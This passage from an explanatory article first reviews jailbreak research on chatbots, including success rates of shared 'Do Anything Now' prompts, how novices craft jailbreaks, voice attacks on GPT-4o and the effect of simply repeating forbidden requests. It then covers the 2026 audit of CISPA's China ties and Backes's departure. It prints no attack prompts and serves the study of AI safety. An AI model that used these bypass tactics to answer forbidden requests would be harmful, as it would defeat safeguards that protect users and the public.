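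The choice of questions explains some of the gap, because Yu and colleagues left out legal and financial advice. It can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-3.5 still answered about 60% of the questions in the six scenarios it normally refused. Different model versions are also a likely cause. A single update to GPT-3.5 cut the success rate of the same prompts from 69% to 10%, so a success rate for "GPT-3.5" means little without the version.

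Yu and colleagues also watched people write jailbreaks, a process that finished prompts don't show. They asked 92 participants, half of whom rated themselves as knowledgeable about jailbreaking, to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Most of the novices began by just typing the request, which always failed. Many of them then found something that worked, including an approach the researchers hadn't seen in the collected prompts. The self-described experts did better overall. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

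These results are consistent with jailbreaking being a hobby open to amateurs. But the participants tried only one task on one model, and a fake news story is easier to get than most forbidden content. In the tests of collected prompts, requests for misinformation had the highest success rate in every category.

### Newer models and later tests

GPT-3.5 and the other models in *Do Anything Now* are more than three years old, so the success rates from 2023 shouldn't be applied to current models. Backes and several of the same colleagues later made a wider comparison, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, and then tested the attacks against eight defences. Some attacks with high success rates were very easy for defences to block. In an earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*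 (2024), popular shared prompts almost never worked on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but none of the defences stopped every attack.

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played the five most effective prompts from *Do Anything Now* to GPT-4o as speech, and only 3.3% of the attempts succeeded. A new attack designed for conversation raised the rate to 77.8%. That increase overstates the new attack's effect, because GPT-4o answered 23.3% of the same 30 questions with no jailbreak. The old prompts were also at a disadvantage because they took almost three minutes to read aloud and GPT-4o sometimes replied before the end.

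An attacker who can keep repeating a request may not need a special prompt. If a model answers a forbidden request 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers more strictly. In an informal manual review, the rate was 42%. Changing the evaluation procedure could also move the same type of attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

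Those tests used Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial chatbots of late 2026, whose developers can add filters and suspend accounts. They still suggest that a single refusal is poor evidence of safety. Developers can block a well-known prompt fairly easily, as OpenAI did in November 2023, but it is much harder to stop someone who rephrases it or tries again.

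### Measuring harmful output

Some jailbreaks also change the tone of a model's answers. One cluster of prompts in *Do Anything Now* demanded swearing in every sentence, so more than 22% of the responses to it were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the original DAN cluster.

Backes and colleagues have studied harmful output in other settings too. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) deals with image generators that produce unsafe pictures and hateful memes, and *HateBench* (2025) tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models. Other work from the group covers toxic chatbot replies, classifiers that flag unsafe images, and prompting language models to moderate content. The group has also measured how reliable ChatGPT's answers are and compared methods for detecting machine-written text.

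## Public views on AI security and the 2026 inquiry at CISPA

Backes and his colleagues published their attacks openly, often with researchers from other institutions. In June 2026 a newspaper report about CISPA's contacts with China turned this openness into a political issue. The centre's owners, the federal government and Saarland, ordered an audit, and Backes left in September.

The preceding months had gone well for Backes and CISPA. CISPA announced on Presseportal an affiliated professorship for Backes at the Technical University of Munich (November 2025) and an honorary doctorate from Leibniz University Hannover (December 2025). In January 2026 NetBird, a start-up from CISPA's incubator, raised €8.5 million. On June 2 the federal research ministry publicly promised the centre the extra €45 million a year.

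### What Handelsblatt reported

On June 18, 2026, the business newspaper Handelsblatt reported on collaborations, joint papers and guest stays between CISPA and institutions in China. It alleged that CISPA had worked with Chinese scientists connected to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*. The newspaper wrote that sensitive data and know-how on AI and cybersecurity could have reached China this way.

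According to Knauth (2026), in *Rehlinger: Vorwürfe gegen Cispa zügig aufklären*, Handelsblatt also reported that 18 of the 19 members of one research group were of Chinese origin and that another group consisted entirely of Chinese researchers. The newspaper pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to work with the intelligence services when asked.

These numbers don't show what any of the researchers did. The law covers every Chinese citizen, so being subject to it isn't evidence that someone passed on secrets, and a person of Chinese origin may not be a Chinese citizen.

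Ties specific to individual researchers would be more informative. Green members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the government about some of these on August 24. In *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, Asar, Lübcke and colleagues (2026) asked whether Chinese state programmes had paid money to CISPA or its research groups since 2019, and on what conditions. They also asked how many CISPA researchers had scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, whose statutes, they wrote, require loyalty to the state. They named the "Backes research group" as the one with 18 members from China. Their questions are not findings, and they rely largely on Handelsblatt's reporting.

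### What the ministry knew

The federal government provides 90% of CISPA's funding and Saarland the other 10%, so the research ministry had a duty to supervise the centre. Asar and colleagues read one of the ministry's earlier answers to parliament as suggesting that the security agencies had told it in 2023 of continuing concerns about CISPA. By their account, there was then a demand for a research security strategy, which is a plan to keep sensitive research from reaching foreign states or militaries illegally or against the funder's interest. CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board on June 10, 2026, eight days before the Handelsblatt article.

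If the Greens are right, roughly three years passed between the warning and a strategy. They asked what the ministry had done in the meantime, and whether it knew when it promised the extra money on June 2 that the security agencies reportedly still had fundamental concerns.

### The audit

On June 22, CISPA's shareholders commissioned an external review. They also released Backes from his operational duties until it was finished, to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. In its announcement, *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026), CISPA stressed that he remained scientific director and said that he supported the step and welcomed the review.

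Work with Chinese partners stopped for the duration of the review. Ministry sources said the review was meant to find out whether security-relevant results had reached foreign bodies and whether anyone had broken the law. Knauth reported that Anke Rehlinger, the premier of Saarland, called an external investigation the fastest and most reliable way to get answers. Forensic specialists at the accounting firm KPMG took on the investigation, and their audit had begun by July 3, when Deutschlandfunk aired the radio report *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026).

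KPMG's report was ready on September 22 and ran to 400 pages. The next day the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, summarised it for the Bundestag's research committee. Löw (2026), in *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor*, gives these conclusions:

- CISPA had not adequately protected its data and trade secrets.
- It had cooperated and published with people and institutions from China that the auditors considered risky.
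- Security-relevant knowledge could have leaked at any time, given how people could get into the research network.
- The auditors could neither confirm nor rule out that any had leaked.

The Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026) also reports the last two points. Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer (2026) write in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* that the auditors found shortcomings in the centre's management as well.

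Bär said that the doors at CISPA had stood wide open. Open doors show that somebody could have taken something, but not that anybody did. The lack of a confirmed leak doesn't clear the centre either, because the auditors said that the data available at CISPA didn't allow a reliable conclusion. If the centre didn't keep records that would show a leak, finding no trace of one is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

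In August, members of the far-right AfD had asked about this kind of record in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know how CISPA logged access to source code and research data, and whether it could automatically detect mass downloads or unusual transfers. The answers would help to show how far the auditors' finding of "neither confirmed nor ruled out" can be relied on.

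### A classified report

Bär said the full report had to be classified as confidential after a legal review. The confidentiality makes the second finding particularly hard to assess, because a "risky" partner could be a university under sanctions, a laboratory that works for the military, or a researcher with a state scholarship, and these would call for very different responses.

The public therefore depends on a summary by the ministry, which is not a neutral party. In August, the Greens asked whether KPMG would also examine the ministry's supervision of CISPA. Bär announced in September that the ministry itself would again fill its seat on the supervisory board, which suggests it considered its earlier oversight too distant.

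The research committee discussed the case again on October 7, and its members were not allowed to talk about it afterwards. *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* (Ronzheimer, 2026) described this as "galloping" secrecy in German research policy and reported that the opposition objected. There may be good reasons to classify parts of the report, since a detailed description of a network's weaknesses would help attackers. That concern applies less to the auditors' criteria for judging a collaboration risky, which other institutes could use to check their own collaborations.

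On September 24, a day after Bär's briefing, the Rhein-Zeitung (*Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa*, 2026) and other sources reported Backes's departure. The timing doesn't show whether he chose to go or had to.

By then the affair had spread beyond CISPA. Handelsblatt had reported in July on other leading German researchers with sensitive contacts in China. After the audit, politicians from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security (*Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen*, 2026). In November the government told parliament that the audit had cost the federal budget about €1.7 million (*Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung*, 2026).

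### Backes's reply

Backes answered his critics in a LinkedIn post after leaving. He wrote that people have different ideas of how research works, and that perhaps someone should explain to the public that exchanging information is the primary goal of science when researchers have deliberately entered a collaboration. He described this exchange as a feature of science, not a bug or a violation. Henschel and colleagues published a German translation of the passage on October 8.

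This is consistent with the concern for medical privacy in his Helmholtz interview, because a scientist can want both to keep patients' records secret and to share the methods for attacking and protecting them.

The reply answers part of the criticism well. If two groups agree to write a paper together, the knowledge they share hasn't "leaked" in any ordinary sense. A joint paper with a Chinese university is also no sign of espionage. The number of such papers therefore measures how much CISPA collaborated, and gives little evidence of whether it lost anything it meant to keep.

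Export controls and sanctions restrict even what people share deliberately, and with whom, so Asar and colleagues asked whether anyone had checked CISPA's sensitive joint papers against these rules before publication. The reply also does not address the finding about the research network. If people could access material that no one had decided to share with them, the openness of science does not justify that access. Jan-Martin Wiarda, a journalist who covers German science policy, reported on September 23 that CISPA's measures were "in no way" adequate to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad.

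### Does publishing an attack help the attacker?

Marc Henrichmann (CDU), who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees Germany's intelligence services, told Handelsblatt that published findings on vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems and disinformation are a security matter of the highest priority if they are associated with researchers connected to China's military. His remarks appear in osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*.

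China's military can read any published paper, whoever wrote it. Henrichmann's concern therefore involves both whether researchers should publish an attack at all and what a co-author learns that a reader doesn't.

Publishing an attack helps defenders if they can act on it and if attackers already know about it or would soon have found it. Hospitals can act on the microRNA study by publishing averages only for larger groups of patients. The jailbreak prompts in the "Do Anything Now" study were already circulating online, but testing them showed which ones worked best. That helps attackers choose a prompt and developers decide what to block first.

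Publishing the malware study is harder to justify, because most of its defences did little or backfired. Attackers could use the idea at once, while detector makers still had to find a remedy. But the attack needed access to the detector's internals or a good substitute, and detector makers who had never heard of the problem wouldn't have been looking for a remedy. Publication was probably still the better choice, but the argument for it depends on the particular attack, not just on the value of openness.

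Besides contributing to the paper, a collaborator may see code and data before release, learn which approaches failed, and pick up skills they can use on other problems. Early access to jailbreak prompts copied from public forums gives a collaborator very little, but early access to a flaw in firmware, the software built into a device, could give them a lot. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and publish once there is a fix, so their collaborators know about an unfixed weakness for weeks or months. Asar and colleagues listed firmware flaws, backdoors and the manipulation of AI models as sensitive topics of joint papers, but the three don't carry the same risk.

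Cutting off collaboration also has drawbacks. *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026), an interview by the Stockholm think tank ISDP with its China specialist Alicia Hennig, acknowledges in its introduction that international partnerships have contributed significantly to scientific progress. Hennig herself emphasizes geopolitical risks. She sees a certain inertia about them, especially in academia, where open science is still the dominant idea.

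### Who should decide

The federal government and Saarland are reorganising CISPA. Markus Weißkopf of the trade publication Research.Table expects power to move from the centre's management to its shareholders, and so to politicians. Bär told Handelsblatt the case showed that research security urgently needs to become more professional across German science, especially for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

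An unpublished ten-point plan for research security has also been circulating. Wiarda wrote on October 5 that carrying it out would be an attack on the autonomy of research institutions and would call into question the traditional relationship between the state and science. The foreword to CISPA's publication *Display* (2026) had described political interference in the autonomy of research institutions as a problem in other countries.

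Wiarda can object to the plan and still take the risk seriously. He also argued that it contradicts the May 2025 recommendations on science and security from the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science policy. The council's paper itself treats "unwanted knowledge outflow" as one dimension of the problem, according to the opposition members whose questions the German government (Bundesregierung) answered in *Maßnahmen zur Forschungssicherheit und zum Aufbau einer nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit* (2025).

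The auditors' findings call for different remedies. Judging whether a foreign partner is too risky requires knowledge of both the research and the partner, and scientists and ministries can reasonably disagree about who should make the final decision. Controlling access to the research network and logging what users copy are ordinary IT security measures, which CISPA could adopt without giving politicians any say over whom its scientists work with.
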